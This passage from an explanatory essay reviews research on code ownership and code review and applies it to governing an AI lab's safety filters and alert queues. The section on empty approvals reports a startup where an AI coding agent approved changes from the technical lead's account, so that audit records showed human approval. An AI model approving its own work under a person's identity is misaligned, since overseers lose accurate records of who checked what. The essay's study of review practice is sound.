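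The number of minor contributors remained significant in all of these models. At least in these projects, good review did not cancel the extra defects associated with having many occasional authors.

Other studies also link more rigorous or expert review to fewer defects. *Investigating Code Review Practices in Defective Files* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2015) examined 11,736 reviews in Qt and found that reviewers had been less rigorous with files that later turned out to be defective. But reviewers of all files mostly asked for changes that would ease maintenance, such as better documentation, and seldom dealt with faulty logic. *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, McIntosh's extended version of the 2014 work, also found that components had fewer defects when their reviewers had more expertise in the code.

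Not all of the results held at a company. *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review*, by Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, repeated the analysis on phone software at Sony Mobile, where roughly a thousand authors had made about 20,000 changes. Neither review coverage nor the amount of time and discussion in reviews helped explain which components had defects. Developers there sat together and discussed changes in person, so the review tool recorded only part of the reviewing.

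Three other measures did matter at Sony. The first was the share of a component's changes written by Sony's own engineers, who did not review every change from outside suppliers. By the study's coefficient, the odds of a defect in a wholly in-house component were about a quarter of those in a wholly external one. The second was how much developers reworked their changes between uploading and merging them. Components with more rework had fewer defects. The third was how often authors were the only people to test their own changes. Components with more self-testing had more defects, and 20 of the 23 senior engineers who gave an opinion agreed that self-testing can bias the test. One engineer defended the practice by saying that nobody else understood his component well enough to test it, which is the situation that advocates of shared ownership want to prevent.

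None of these studies assigned reviews at random, and teams tend to skip review for code they already neglect. QtSerialPort, for example, is a Qt subsystem that was developed in an experimental area with lax rules and later had many defects. Some of those defects probably came from the same neglect that led to the skipped reviews.

### How much does another reviewer add?

Suppose that each reviewer misses a given flaw 30% of the time, a figure chosen for illustration. If whether one reviewer misses it has no bearing on whether another does, the chance that all *n* reviewers miss it is the individual rate *q* multiplied by itself *n* times:

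$$P(\text{all miss}) = q^n$$

If each reviewer independently misses 30% of flaws, then out of 1,000 flawed changes, one reviewer would miss 300, two would both miss 90, and three would all miss 27.

Reviewers' mistakes are rarely so independent. They may all trust the same misleading description of the change, rely on the same incomplete tests or have learned the same wrong rule from the same colleague. Engineers who study the reliability of machinery call this common-cause failure, where one shared cause makes several checks fail together. Two AI reviewers built on one model may share errors for the same reason. If a fraction β of each reviewer's misses comes from a shared cause, a standard approximation is

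$$P(\text{all miss}) \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^n$$

With β at one fifth, the first term is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. Two reviewers both miss the flaw about 12% of the time, and three all miss it about 7% of the time. An exact calculation gives 12.1% and 7.6%. The first term doesn't contain *n*, so adding reviewers can't bring the rate below 6%.

The table compares these two cases with a third, in which reviewers relax because others are looking and each misses half of the flaws.

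| Reviewers | Careful, independent | Careful, a fifth of misses shared | Careless, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 9% | 11.8% | 25% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 6.0% | 0.1% |

Three careless, independent reviewers all miss a flaw 12.5% of the time, compared with 9% for two careful ones. Four careless reviewers do better, so adding reviewers can make up for carelessness if they don't become more careless as the group grows. If a fifth of each reviewer's misses come from a cause shared by the whole group, it takes five careless reviewers to match two careful ones.

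Making reviewers more different from one another can help more than adding another reviewer. With three careful reviewers, halving the shared portion of their misses, from a fifth to a tenth, lowers the chance that they all miss a flaw from 7.4% to 5.0%. Adding a similar fourth reviewer lowers it only to 6.3%. These figures illustrate Raymond's point about variety. In the example of the evaluation harness that cuts off a model's answers, ten people who read the same summary of scores will probably all conclude that the model lacks the ability, while one person who opens the answers will see that they stop mid-sentence.

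### When everyone expects someone else to look

Psychologists call the careless case diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk to one another over an intercom from separate rooms. Each student then heard a recording that sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

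If five people each have a 31% chance of acting, and act independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. That is almost exactly the chance that a lone listener acts, so by this rough calculation the four additional listeners did not make the victim more likely to get help.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, applied this idea to security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people wanted more guards at nuclear facilities, but Sagan argued that adding guards could make the facilities less safe. Each guard may leave the watching to the others. An added guard may also be an insider who helps the attackers, so the backup itself can cause the system to fail. Managers who believe the extra guards protect them may also take greater risks.

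Sagan's second point applies more strongly to shared editing than to shared review. Suppose each person who can edit a filter has a 1% chance each year of making a damaging change that goes uncaught. With ten editors, the chance of at least one such change in a year is about 10%, and with fifty it is about 39%. A reviewer who can approve or block changes but can't make them doesn't add another way for flaws to get in.

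Supporters of review reply that a team can keep several reviewers and avoid much of the shirking by assigning the work. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial of this at Meta, covering 12,500 engineers who wrote code. Engineers there often ask a whole team for a review, and each member may think someone else will do it. For half of the engineers in the trial, software also assigned each such request to one person, picked at random from the three reviewers it ranked highest. Time in review fell by 11.6%, with no significant change in how long reviewers looked at each code change. Changes that already had a named reviewer did not slow down. Meta then adopted the system for every request that named only a team.

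The trial shows that diffusion of responsibility slows code review and that a simple remedy works, but it did not measure defects. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) measured them in 66,318 changes to Mozilla's Firefox browser. About a third of the changes went to a group, any member of which could review them, and most of the rest went to a person the author had chosen. Changes sent to a group had 0.70 times the odds of causing a regression, a bug that breaks something that used to work. At that ratio, a change with a 25% chance of causing a regression after individual review would have about a 19% chance after group review.

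Extra reviewers can't explain the difference, because both kinds of request averaged 1.16 completed reviews. The total number of reviewers also had no significant relationship to regressions, though few changes had enough reviewers to test this properly. Kucera and colleagues think a group member who volunteers may be a better reviewer than the person an author picks, which would fit Raymond's remark about self-selected contributors. They also say that teams that rarely use group review may cause more regressions for other reasons, so the lower odds may partly reflect which teams use it.

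Group requests at Mozilla were no slower than individual ones either, which seems to conflict with the Meta result. Mozilla's rules may explain this. Several of its teams require a member's approval before a change can go in, and some delete the group request once somebody has taken the change, so the others know they don't need to review it. Whoever wrote the change is also waiting and has good reason to chase a reviewer. At Meta, the software named a reviewer in addition to the team. Both companies' arrangements let many people see a change while making one of them act on it.

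A lab could copy either arrangement for changes to its guardrail code, but alerts from a monitoring system are harder to handle. An engineer whose change sits in a queue will complain, but no one presses for an alert to be read, and the person it might incriminate would rather it wasn't. If diffusion of responsibility slows code reviews even when an author is pressing for them, it could plausibly do more damage in a shared alert queue, so the case for naming one responsible person is stronger for alerts than for code reviews.

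## The case for a named owner with separate reviewers

In the middle view between concentrated and shared ownership, a person or team is formally responsible for each component, such as a filter or an alert queue. Other engineers may change it, but a qualified person who did not write the change must approve it. Supporters of concentrated ownership worry about people editing code they don't know, while supporters of shared ownership worry about code that only one person ever looks at. The middle view tries to address both problems by controlling who approves changes instead of who makes them. The Office engineers at Microsoft accepted many authors for a file as long as an expert approved each change.

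The engineer who raised a risk threshold for her medical product also weakened a filter for questions about poisons. Under strict ownership, she would have had to ask the filter's maintainer to make the change and wait, while collective ownership would have let her make it without asking. Under the middle view, she writes the change herself, and the maintainer reviews it and points out that the poison filter uses the same threshold. This works only if the maintainer knows the code better than she does and reads the change carefully.

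### Counting reviewers as owners

The Windows researchers gave people credit only for the changes they wrote. In their 2016 study of Qt and OpenStack, Thongtanunam and colleagues also gave credit for reviewing. They define the review-specific ownership of a developer *D* in a component *M* as

$$\text{RSO}(D,M) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{r(D,M)} p(D,k)}{C(M)}$$

Here *C(M)* is the number of changes to the component, *r(D,M)* is the number of those changes that *D* reviewed, and *p(D,k)* is *D*'s share of the credit for reviewing change *k*. The researchers calculated that share in two ways, by splitting the credit equally among a change's reviewers and by dividing it according to how many comments each wrote.

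Suppose Dana, who wrote 3 of the 100 changes in the earlier example, reviewed 15 others alone and 10 more with one colleague. If reviewers of the same change get equal credit, her review-specific ownership is (15 × 1 + 10 × ½) / 100, or 20%. If credit instead depends on each reviewer's share of the comments, and she wrote three quarters of the comments on the shared reviews, it is 22.5%.

The researchers sorted contributors into four categories, using a 5% threshold for both writing and reviewing. They then compared components that had a defect after release with those that had none. The table gives the results for equal credit.

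| Category | Example | Where these people made up a larger share of contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Minor author, minor reviewer | Someone who fixed a typo and left | Defective components, in all six releases |
| Minor author, major reviewer | Dana | Defect-free components, in all six releases |
| Major author, minor reviewer | Ana, if she reviews nobody else's work | Defective components in both Qt releases; no consistent pattern in OpenStack |
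| Major author, major reviewer | Ben, if he also reviews often | Defect-free components, in every release except Qt 5.0 |

The study covered two releases of Qt and four of OpenStack. The researchers kept only the components in which every change had been reviewed, 2,347 across the six releases, so that unreviewed code would not distort the comparison. They measured code-writing and reviewing activity over the six months before each release and looked for bug fixes in the two months after it.

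Between 67% and 86% of the people who contributed to a component had reviewed changes but written none. On average, these people had taken part in reviewing 21% to 39% of the component's changes. In Qt, about half of them were on the project's official list of core developers. Core developers had written nothing in more than half of Qt's components, but they had reviewed changes in at least 92% of them. A researcher who looked only at authorship would conclude that core developers had neglected much of Qt.

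The differences in the table could come from component size. To check this, the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the probability that a component has at least one defect, controlling for size, churn and how widely the changes were spread across files. The proportion of contributors who had neither written nor reviewed much was significant in five of the six releases. Defects were more likely in components where this proportion was higher, and in four releases the probability rose quickly once the proportion passed half. The top author's share of the changes was not significant in any model that included it. The top reviewer's share was significant in two releases but explained little.

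This changes how to read the Windows finding about minor contributors. In Qt and OpenStack, minor authors who were major reviewers were more common in components without defects, which suggests that having many occasional authors is not harmful in itself. The danger seems to come from people who are unfamiliar with the code, and a person can know code well without having written much of it. Rahman and Devanbu's finding that experience with the particular file matters most supports this. Thongtanunam and colleagues advise teams to look harder at changes from people who have neither written nor reviewed much in a component, and not to treat a component as risky just because many of its regular reviewers seldom write code. By the same reasoning, a product engineer who has edited a filter's settings only twice but reviewed them for a year is probably a safer person to edit them than her edit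 count alone would indicate.

One problem with this interpretation is that the number of contributors was so closely correlated with the proportion of unfamiliar ones that the researchers had to drop the number from their models. The correlation is partly arithmetic. No more than 19 people can each have written over 5% of a component's changes, so in a crowded component most people will fall below the threshold however well they know the code. The models therefore can't fully separate the effects of unfamiliarity and crowding, which was also a difficulty with the Windows data. Teams may also ask people who already know the code to review it, in which case reviewing reflects expertise rather than building it.

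The evidence that review prevents defects is weaker than the evidence about authorship. Mockus (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated an earlier analysis and added data from Chrome. The estimated effect of review depended heavily on which other measures were in the model, and models without any review measures fitted the data as well or better. Earlier defects, component size and authorship were most strongly related to later defects. Changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files that already had many defects, so a file's history may explain some of the link McIntosh and colleagues found between undiscussed changes and bugs.

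### Module owners at Mozilla and directory owners at Google

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, divides its code into modules and appoints an owner for each. Nobody may add code to a module without approval from its owner or a "peer", another expert the owner has chosen. Owners must have a peer review their own code. According to Mozilla's *Code Review FAQ*, a change that touches several modules should generally have approval from an owner or peer of each, though there are exceptions for changes across the whole codebase, such as an edit to text that many modules display.

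In return for this power, Mozilla expects owners to respond to proposed changes. An owner may refuse or postpone a change but should give the reasons in the bug report, and an owner who often delays can expect the group that oversees all the modules to step in. Mozilla has learned that an excellent programmer can be a poor owner, so its criteria go beyond technical skill and include a willingness to judge contributions on their merits, wherever they come from.

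Mozilla separates owning a module from receiving its bug reports because the two jobs require different skills. A lab could divide responsibility for its monitoring system in the same way, with one named owner who decides how the detector changes and another who makes sure that somebody answers each alert.

Because Mozilla records its owners by name, anyone can see where one is missing. Mozilla's *Governance* page lists at least six Firefox modules as having no owner, including those for media playback and user preferences, and two of the six also have no current peers listed. Calculating ownership shares would still have identified a top contributor for each module.

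Under a rule on the same page, owners may add and remove peers without consulting anyone, so the person who approves an owner's change is someone the owner picked and can dismiss. That may be harmless when both want a working browser. But in a lab, the owner of a filter may be under pressure to ship a product, so the filter would be safer with a reviewer the owner can't replace.

Google lists the owners of each directory in its codebase, and their authority extends to the directories below it. Google requires a check by a second engineer, approval from an owner, and approval from someone trained in the style of the programming language. When different people do these jobs, the second engineer concentrates on whether the code works, and the owner considers whether it belongs in the directory and whether the team can maintain it. In most reviews, though, one person does all three jobs.

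The two companies differ most when the owner writes the change. Mozilla requires approval from a peer who knows the module, while Google accepts approval from a second engineer who isn't an expert on the directory, as long as the owner is also trained in the language. If review is useful because the reviewer knows the code, Mozilla's rule is the better model for guardrail code. Neither company's rules include figures on defects. Google's account cites an old IBM study that found defects take less time to fix when programmers discover them early, and it ranks making code understandable above catching mistakes as a reason for review.

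### Naming owners on GitHub

GitHub's CODEOWNERS files have dates, so researchers can observe what happens when a project starts naming owners. Lulla and colleagues searched the 10,000 most popular GitHub projects, measured by stars, and found 645 with a valid file. They drew 222 at random from the 562 that were active software projects and analyzed about 844,000 proposed changes. Of the 645 projects, 430 named owners for at least 90% of their files and 127 for no more than 10%. Narrower rules often cover build settings, lists of outside software and similar files, where a small edit can affect the whole product. The nearest equivalent at an AI lab is the settings file for a safety filter.

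The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares activity just before and just after an event. They counted the actions of all the named owners together in half-month periods for about a year on each side of the date when each project adopted its file. They left out the month immediately before and the month immediately after, when people might have been preparing or adjusting. In outline, they fitted

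$$\text{activity} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 A + \beta_3 (A \times t)$$

where *t* is the time since adoption and *A* is 0 before adoption and 1 after it. The term $\beta_2$ measures the sudden jump at adoption, and $\beta_3$ measures any change in the trend.

After projects adopted a CODEOWNERS file, named owners' review activity jumped by 2,686 actions per half-month, compared with an average of roughly 5,200 in the year before. Their approvals and merges jumped by 1,343. The trends did not change reliably. Some of the jump probably had other causes, since the owners also began writing more code, which the file doesn't require. Projects may adopt the file as they are expanding, for example. To allow for growth, Lulla and colleagues also compared activity per proposed change over the following year. Named owners did 26% more review work and 36% more approving and merging per change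 than before, but only 7% more writing.

Total human review per change stayed about the same. Named owners' share of it rose from 20% to 25%, the share done by people who had written much of the code fell from 45% to 32%, and everyone else's share rose from 35% to 43%. The file therefore seems to have moved review work toward the named owners without adding any. Having the main authors review less could be a loss if they knew the code best.

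It is uncertain how well the named owners know the code, since most of them were not among their project's hundred most frequent committers. Lulla and colleagues suggest that many of these owners review more than they write. If so, they would be the kind of major reviewers that the 2016 study found in defect-free components. But of the ten such owners whose records the paper lists, only four had reviewed more changes than they had committed, and three had no recorded activity between 2022 and 2024.

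A named owner reviewed, approved or merged only 19% of proposed changes. The true rate is higher, because many of these changes touched no owned file, and others touched only files owned by teams whose members GitHub doesn't reveal. In the 120 projects with at least ten changes that an individual owner was responsible for, owners in the median project approved 41% of those changes. Owners approved at least 90% in only 15 projects, so their approval was probably optional in most of the others.

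Lulla and colleagues measured how long changes took to merge, how many comments and reviews they received, and who did the work. They did not measure defects. Their study is good evidence that naming owners involves them in more reviews, but it provides no evidence about whether the code improved.

### When approval becomes a formality

Critics of required approval point out that a recorded approval doesn't prove that anybody read the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes an extreme case at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers that makes credit analysis software. The company required every change to its main code to have approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding routine updates by a bot, all 263 merges in the first half of October 2026 met the rule. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an AI coding agent had submitted from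 the technical lead's account. An auditor would see these as ordinary approvals by a senior engineer, but Manji, the technical lead, had made only some of the decisions himself. He left the others to the agents and kept no record of which were which.

The approvals by the company's two other engineers also varied in value. One of them called re-approving a change that had only been brought up to date "close to zero effort". That engineer also approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure, but both went in without the fix because GitHub can't register a conditional approval. Both engineers thought review had mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data. On another change, the first engineer ran a test five times and it failed three times, although the automatic check had passed. These are two people's recollections from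 one small company, but they fit the results from Qt, where components had fewer defects when reviewers had discussed the changes.

The 2016 study of Qt and OpenStack partly answers the critics, because it counted people as reviewers only if they had written at least one comment. The association between familiar reviewers and fewer defects therefore applies to reviewers who took an active part, and a lab whose reviewers only click "approve" has no reason to expect the same benefit.

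Some kinds of empty approval are easy to block. Manji proposes listing only people in the code-owners file and requiring approval from one of them. Agents could still comment, but their approvals would not count. Chromium similarly limits its Rubber Stamper bot, which can approve changes it can verify as safe, such as an exact reversal of an earlier change. The bot never gives an owner's approval, because otherwise one person could quietly undo a security fix. A lab could adopt the same rule for reversals in its guardrail code.

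Google's engineers often approve a change while asking for small corrections and trust the author to make them. This saves a round of review and probably works well among colleagues who know each other. At Bashi AI, the same habit let two changes through without the requested corrections. Where a mistake would weaken a safety filter, a reviewer who wants a correction should withhold approval until the correction is in the code. The reviewer should also check more than what the author supplied, because a reviewer who checks only the author's own tests will add much less protection than calculations based on independent reviewers would suggest.

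### When owners become bottlenecks

If only a few people may approve changes to a component, everyone else has to wait for them. This happened when Mozilla split two large Firefox modules into smaller ones with separate peers. Changes that crossed the new boundaries needed several approvals, and reviews became slower. As a Mozilla developer recalls in *Thoughts on the module system* (2017), the project then let every peer review any code in the two original modules, as long as they turned away changes they did not understand well enough. The developer calls this a success, without giving figures, and proposes extending it to the whole codebase while leaving design disputes to the module owners. Mozilla's current rules still generally require approval from each affected module.

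The old arrangement was slow because the owner also had to review every change. A component needs someone to settle disagreements and answer for the result, but many people may be qualified to check an ordinary change. For a safety filter, the lab could name one owner and train six reviewers. The owner would then need to handle only unusual changes, such as a new exemption for a product.

Google also keeps the wait short by expecting a first response within 24 working hours and asking authors to limit most changes to about 200 lines. One reviewer is normally enough, because in Google's experience the first approval matters most and the effort of adding reviewers soon outweighs the benefit. Chromium prefers many directories with a few specific owners each, tells overloaded owners to recruit more, and regularly removes owners who have stopped contributing. When its owners are busy, someone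 who knows the details often reviews a change first, and the owner then gives it a quicker, higher-level check.

The GitHub study offers limited reassurance about delay. After adoption, the trend in merge times bent downward in 19% of projects and upward in 13%, and for most of the rest the change wasn't statistically significant. But Lulla and colleagues did not measure bottlenecks, and owners' approval was probably optional in most of these projects, so a busy owner couldn't have held up the work. If a project required a single named owner's approval, work on the owned files would stop whenever that owner was on holiday.

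Emergencies need a separate rule. Chromium lets the engineers on duty bypass the owners to undo a change that has broken something, and the Rubber Stamper bot can replace the second reviewer if the reversal is exact. A lab might similarly let an on-call engineer restore the last approved version of a filter at night. But if the faulty change had also closed a gap in the filter, undoing it would reopen the gap, so the engineer should have to notify the owner at once.

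## Does concentrated ownership cause fewer defects?

In the Windows study by Bird and colleagues, components with many minor contributors tended to fail more. This would justify strict ownership rules if the contributors caused the failures, but the correlation could have other explanations. Large, busy components may attract both contributors and bugs, and buggy components may attract people to fix them. The pattern may also depend on whether researchers compare libraries, directories or files.

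### Large, busy components

In a hypothetical company, one change in twenty introduces a defect no matter who makes it, so ownership has no effect on quality. The table shows six of its components.

| Component | Changes | Minor contributors | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 200 | 5 | 10 |
| D | 200 | 12 | 10 |
| E | 400 | 10 | 20 |
| F | 400 | 25 | 20 |

The number of minor contributors has a rank correlation of 0.84 with defects if tied components share the average of their ranks, compared with 0.86 for Windows Vista before release. But the relationship disappears when we compare components with the same number of changes. For example, F has 15 more minor contributors than E, but both have 20 defects. If a manager barred the minor contributors from F, other people would make their changes and F would still have 20 defects.

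The 5% threshold strengthens the illusion because the smallest components can't have any minor contributors. In a component with 20 or fewer changes, anyone who makes one change has made at least 5% of them.

Real components rarely match this neatly, so researchers often use a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two quantities would follow each other if a third stayed the same. With *m* for minor contributors, *b* for bugs and *s* for size, the formula is

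$$r_{mb\cdot s} = \frac{r_{mb} - r_{ms}\,r_{bs}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ms}^2)(1-r_{bs}^2)}}$$

If the number of minor contributors correlates at 0.7 with bugs, and both correlate at 0.8 with size, the partial correlation controlling for size is (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17. Size would then account for most of the original 0.7.

*Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, 2014) applied this method to seven open-source Java projects and the bugs found in them after release. The table gives the results for packages, Java's groups of related files, using each project's whole history.

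| Project | Size and bugs | Minor contributors and bugs | Minor contributors and bugs, size held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| JDT | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| PDE | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Ant | 0.56 | 0.44 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Camel | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Log4J | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.38 (not significant) |
| Lucene | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The researchers concluded that ownership and bugs are unrelated among modules of similar size, but their figures support a milder conclusion. Holding size constant weakened the correlation in every project, but a weak or moderate one remained in five of the seven. Some projects had too few packages for a reliable test, which is probably why Log4J's correlation of 0.38 is not significant. The top contributor's share was less strongly correlated with bugs than the number of minor contributors was. With size held constant,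 its correlation was significant only in Camel, where it was weak (−0.22). The researchers adjusted only for size, so differences in how often people edited each package could explain some of the remaining correlation.

Another weakness of the data was that most projects in such collections used Subversion, which records who added a change to the code but not who wrote it. Outsiders usually send their changes to a core developer, who adds them, so the records omit many of the occasional contributors that the study was about. For their 2015 study, Foucault and colleagues chose seven projects that used Git, which records both people. The projects were in six programming languages and included jQuery, Rails and Mono.

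This time the relationship was clear. The number of minor contributors had a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.80 with bug fixes after release, and the top share had a negative correlation in every project, though a negligible one in PHPUnit. But the number of minor contributors closely tracked the total number of developers. The two had a correlation of 0.896 to 0.996, depending on the project, so the researchers dropped the minor-contributor count from their regressions as redundant. Open-source projects have many people who make a change or two and leave. Between 50% and 79% of the developers in these projects were minor contributors to everything they worked on, whereas most Windows developers were major contributors to at least one component.

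Foucault and colleagues then estimated how much each remaining measure helped to explain the number of bugs. The answer can depend on the order in which measures enter the equation. For example, size might explain 50% of the variation when it goes in first, with the number of developers then adding 5 points, while the number of developers explains 45% when it goes in first, with size then adding 10. Averaging over both orders credits size with 30 points and the number of developers with 25. The researchers applied a method of this kind to six measures. In each of the seven projects, the most important measure was size, the number of edits or the number of developers. The top contributor's share contributed a negligible amount in five projects. These rankings are rough because the projects had between 16 and 184 modules each and the measures overlap heavily.

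These results are stronger evidence against ownership shares as a predictor of defects than against crowding. The number of developers was one of the best predictors, so a team with many people in one module still had reason to worry. Dividing those people into major and minor contributors added nothing to the prediction.

Other researchers doubt that even the number of developers matters much. In *Using Developer Information as a Factor for Fault Prediction* (2007), Weyuker, Ostrand and Bell built a model that picked out the 20% of a system's files most likely to have faults. Those files contained 83.9% of the faults when the model excluded the number of developers and 84.9% when it included that number. In a 2008 study of four industrial systems, they concluded that the number of developers is not a major influence on faults. Madeyski and Jureczko (2015), however, recommend including the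 number of distinct committers in models that predict defects.

The number of developers who edit a file could affect how many bugs it has, even if that number adds little to a prediction. Big files tend to have many developers, so a model that already uses a file's size gains little from a count of its developers. The AT&T result is good evidence that a company can find its faulty files without knowing who edited them, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the company restricted who could edit them.

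### Bugs that attract people

Bugs can also increase a component's number of minor contributors. Suppose four engineers make 100 changes to a component and testers then find 12 bugs in it. If the engineers are busy and 12 colleagues fix one bug each, the component gains 12 minor contributors because of the bugs. Foucault and colleagues note that many occasional contributors to open-source projects fix a single bug and never return.

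Greiler and colleagues found much the same results at Microsoft whether or not they counted bug fixes. This rules out the most direct way defects could spread ownership, which is by bringing in more people to fix them. But more people might also work on a defect-prone component to restructure it, write extra tests or add logging, and those changes would not count as bug fixes.

Developers edit a component and find bugs in it during the same months before a release, so the edits could cause the bugs or the bugs could prompt the edits. A failure that customers report after release can't have caused an earlier edit. In Vista, the correlation between minor contributors and failures was weaker after release than before it, but still substantial. This doesn't settle whether minor contributors cause failures, because a component that was fragile before release will probably still be fragile afterwards.

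Engineers may also be less likely to keep ownership of bad code. Borg, Tornhill and Mones (2023), in *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues*, examined 48,644 edits in 40 private codebases from 18 companies. All three worked for CodeScene, which sells a tool that grades code quality, and the companies were its customers. In healthy files, most edits came from people who had made either less than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the file's changes. In the worst files, most edits came from people who had made a very small share of the changes. The data can't show whether these files got worse because nobody owned them or whether engineers avoided them because they were bad.

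Borg and colleagues also measured how long developers took to resolve issues. Marginal owners, who had made less than a tenth of a file's changes, took 45% longer on small changes in the worst files than in healthy ones. On large changes, they took 93% longer in the worst files than in files of middling quality. Both figures compare marginal owners only with each other, so neither shows that a file's main author would have been faster. The effects were also small relative to the spread in the data, and only about 1% of the edits involved the worst files. Experience on the project had no relationship to speed. The study is better evidence for tidying code before newcomers work on it than for giving it an owner. A lab with tangled filter settings could expect newcomers to be slow with them under any ownership rule.

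### Libraries, directories and files

A pattern among libraries may not hold among the files inside them. Suppose library X has three files with 1, 2 and 3 contributors and 3, 2 and 1 bugs, respectively, while library Y has three files with 4, 5 and 6 contributors and 9, 8 and 7 bugs. Files in X average 2 contributors and 2 bugs, and files in Y average 5 contributors and 8 bugs, so the library with more contributors per file also has more bugs per file. But within each library, a file with one more contributor has one fewer bug. A manager who saw only the library averages and limited how many people could edit each file might be removing people who were preventing bugs.

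Sociologists and epidemiologists call this mistake the ecological fallacy. *Ecological inference in empirical software engineering* (Posnett, Filkov and Devanbu, 2011) brought the idea to software research and used data from 18 open-source projects to illustrate the risk of drawing conclusions from aggregated components.

The choice of unit of analysis has affected results on ownership, but not in a consistent direction. The next table shows the range of rank correlations between the top contributor's share and bugs.

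| Data | Files | Directories or packages |
|---|---|---|
| Six releases of Microsoft products | −0.48 to −0.25 | −0.65 to −0.42 |
| Seven Java projects, whole history | −0.36 to 0.02 | −0.49 to 0.23 |
| Nine Brightsquid projects | −0.89 to −0.17 | −0.33 to 0.58 |

At Microsoft, the link between stronger ownership and fewer bugs was tighter for directories than for files. At Brightsquid, a Canadian maker of secure messaging software for doctors and dentists, the link was strong for files but close to zero for directories, where it averaged 0.02.

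Koana and colleagues studied Brightsquid to compare it with Microsoft and the 2015 open-source projects. To their surprise, files with more minor contributors did not have clearly more bugs (an average correlation of 0.17), but files with more major contributors did (0.68). This appears to reverse the Windows result, but the threshold for minor contributors, less than 5% of a file's changes, probably explains much of the difference. Nobody can fall below 5% unless a file has more than 20 changes. Many of Brightsquid's files probably had fewer, which would make nearly everyone who changed them a major contributor. Consistent with this, the correlation for major contributors is identical to the one for all contributors in six of the nine projects. The average for all contributors was 0.69, so Brightsquid's files follow the familiar pattern of more bugs in files with more contributors. The paper's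 abstract reports no strong link between the number of developers and bugs, but the weak correlation behind that statement (0.28) appears to be for the number of edits.

Size, churn and complexity explained an average of 58% of the variation in bugs at Brightsquid. Adding either the number of minor contributors or the total number of contributors raised this to about 66%. So contributor counts explained somewhat more than those three measures alone there too, and again it made almost no difference whether the researchers counted all contributors or only minor ones.

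Brightsquid had many occasional contributors because it gave each customer request to a developer who knew that customer, and that developer edited whatever code the request involved. The company accepted weaker ownership in return for developers who understood what the user needed. A lab makes a similar trade when it lets the engineer who works with doctors adjust the filter for a medical product.

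Researchers also get different answers depending on the period they cover. In Equinox, one of the Java projects, the top contributor's share of edits to a package had a correlation of 0.60 with bugs when the 2014 study counted only edits in the five months since the previous release, and −0.49 when it counted all edits. The positive correlation is more likely to come from packages nobody had edited recently, which counted as having no owner and had few bugs, than from strong ownership causing bugs.

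The same problem affects the best recent evidence for ownership shares. Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn trained models to predict defective files in one release from data on the previous one, including 59 other measures of the code and its history. The commit-based share was the most important measure, followed by the number of major contributors by commits. The share based on lines of code ranked only sixth. In the typical release, the commit-based share also had the most influence on 97% of the correct predictions of defective files. But files that nobody edited during the cycle, which have no commit-based owner, rarely had defects (about 2% of them in the typical release), so the share may partly reflect whether anybody edited the file.

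Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn suggest turning the models' rules into plans. If a rule links top shares below 50% to bugs, a team could keep the top share above 50% to reduce the risk. But a rule that predicts bugs doesn't show that changing ownership would prevent them. A model trained on the six invented components would correctly flag the ones with many minor contributors, yet removing those people wouldn't prevent any bugs.

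### What survives the objections

*A Mosaic of Perspectives* (2025), a paper on what ownership means to software engineers, describes the correlation between code ownership and faults as still unclear despite many studies.

The best-supported finding is that components with many contributors tend to have more defects. This held in Windows, most of the open-source projects and Brightsquid's files. Size and activity explain much of this but, at least at Microsoft, not all of it. Separating minor from major contributors helped a little in Windows and made no useful difference in the 2015 projects. The top contributor's share, the measure closest to single ownership, has the weakest support. It added little in Windows or in most of the open-source projects, with the 2024 prediction models as the main exception.

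Unfamiliarity with the code, which the review data from Qt and OpenStack suggested, is still the most plausible cause of the defects. If it is the cause, raising the main author's share of the changes might not reduce defects when the other editors already know the code.

### Assigning owners at random

A reorganization can serve as a rough experiment. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ownership and Contribution Alignment and Code Technical Debt* (Zabardast, Gonzalez-Huerta and colleagues, 2023) followed ten components of an accounting system for three years. One team owned them until early 2021, when the company split the team in two and divided the components between the halves. Some components ended up with a team that had written little of their code. The researchers measured how much of the work on each component came from its official owners, and used an automatic tool to estimate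 the time needed per line of code to repair known weaknesses.

Eight components had enough data from both periods. In five of them, the owners' contribution fell significantly after the split. Estimated repair time per line then rose in three of the five, fell in one and stayed the same in one. In the component with the largest fall, from 84% of the work to 35%, repair time rose by about 6%. In another, the owners' contribution fell from 69% to 42% and repair time dropped by a third. For comparison, among the three components whose owners contributed about as much as before, repair time fell in two and rose in one. The split therefore had no consistent effect. The evidence is also limited because the tool estimated repair time rather than counting failures, and managers had divided the components by subject, not at random.

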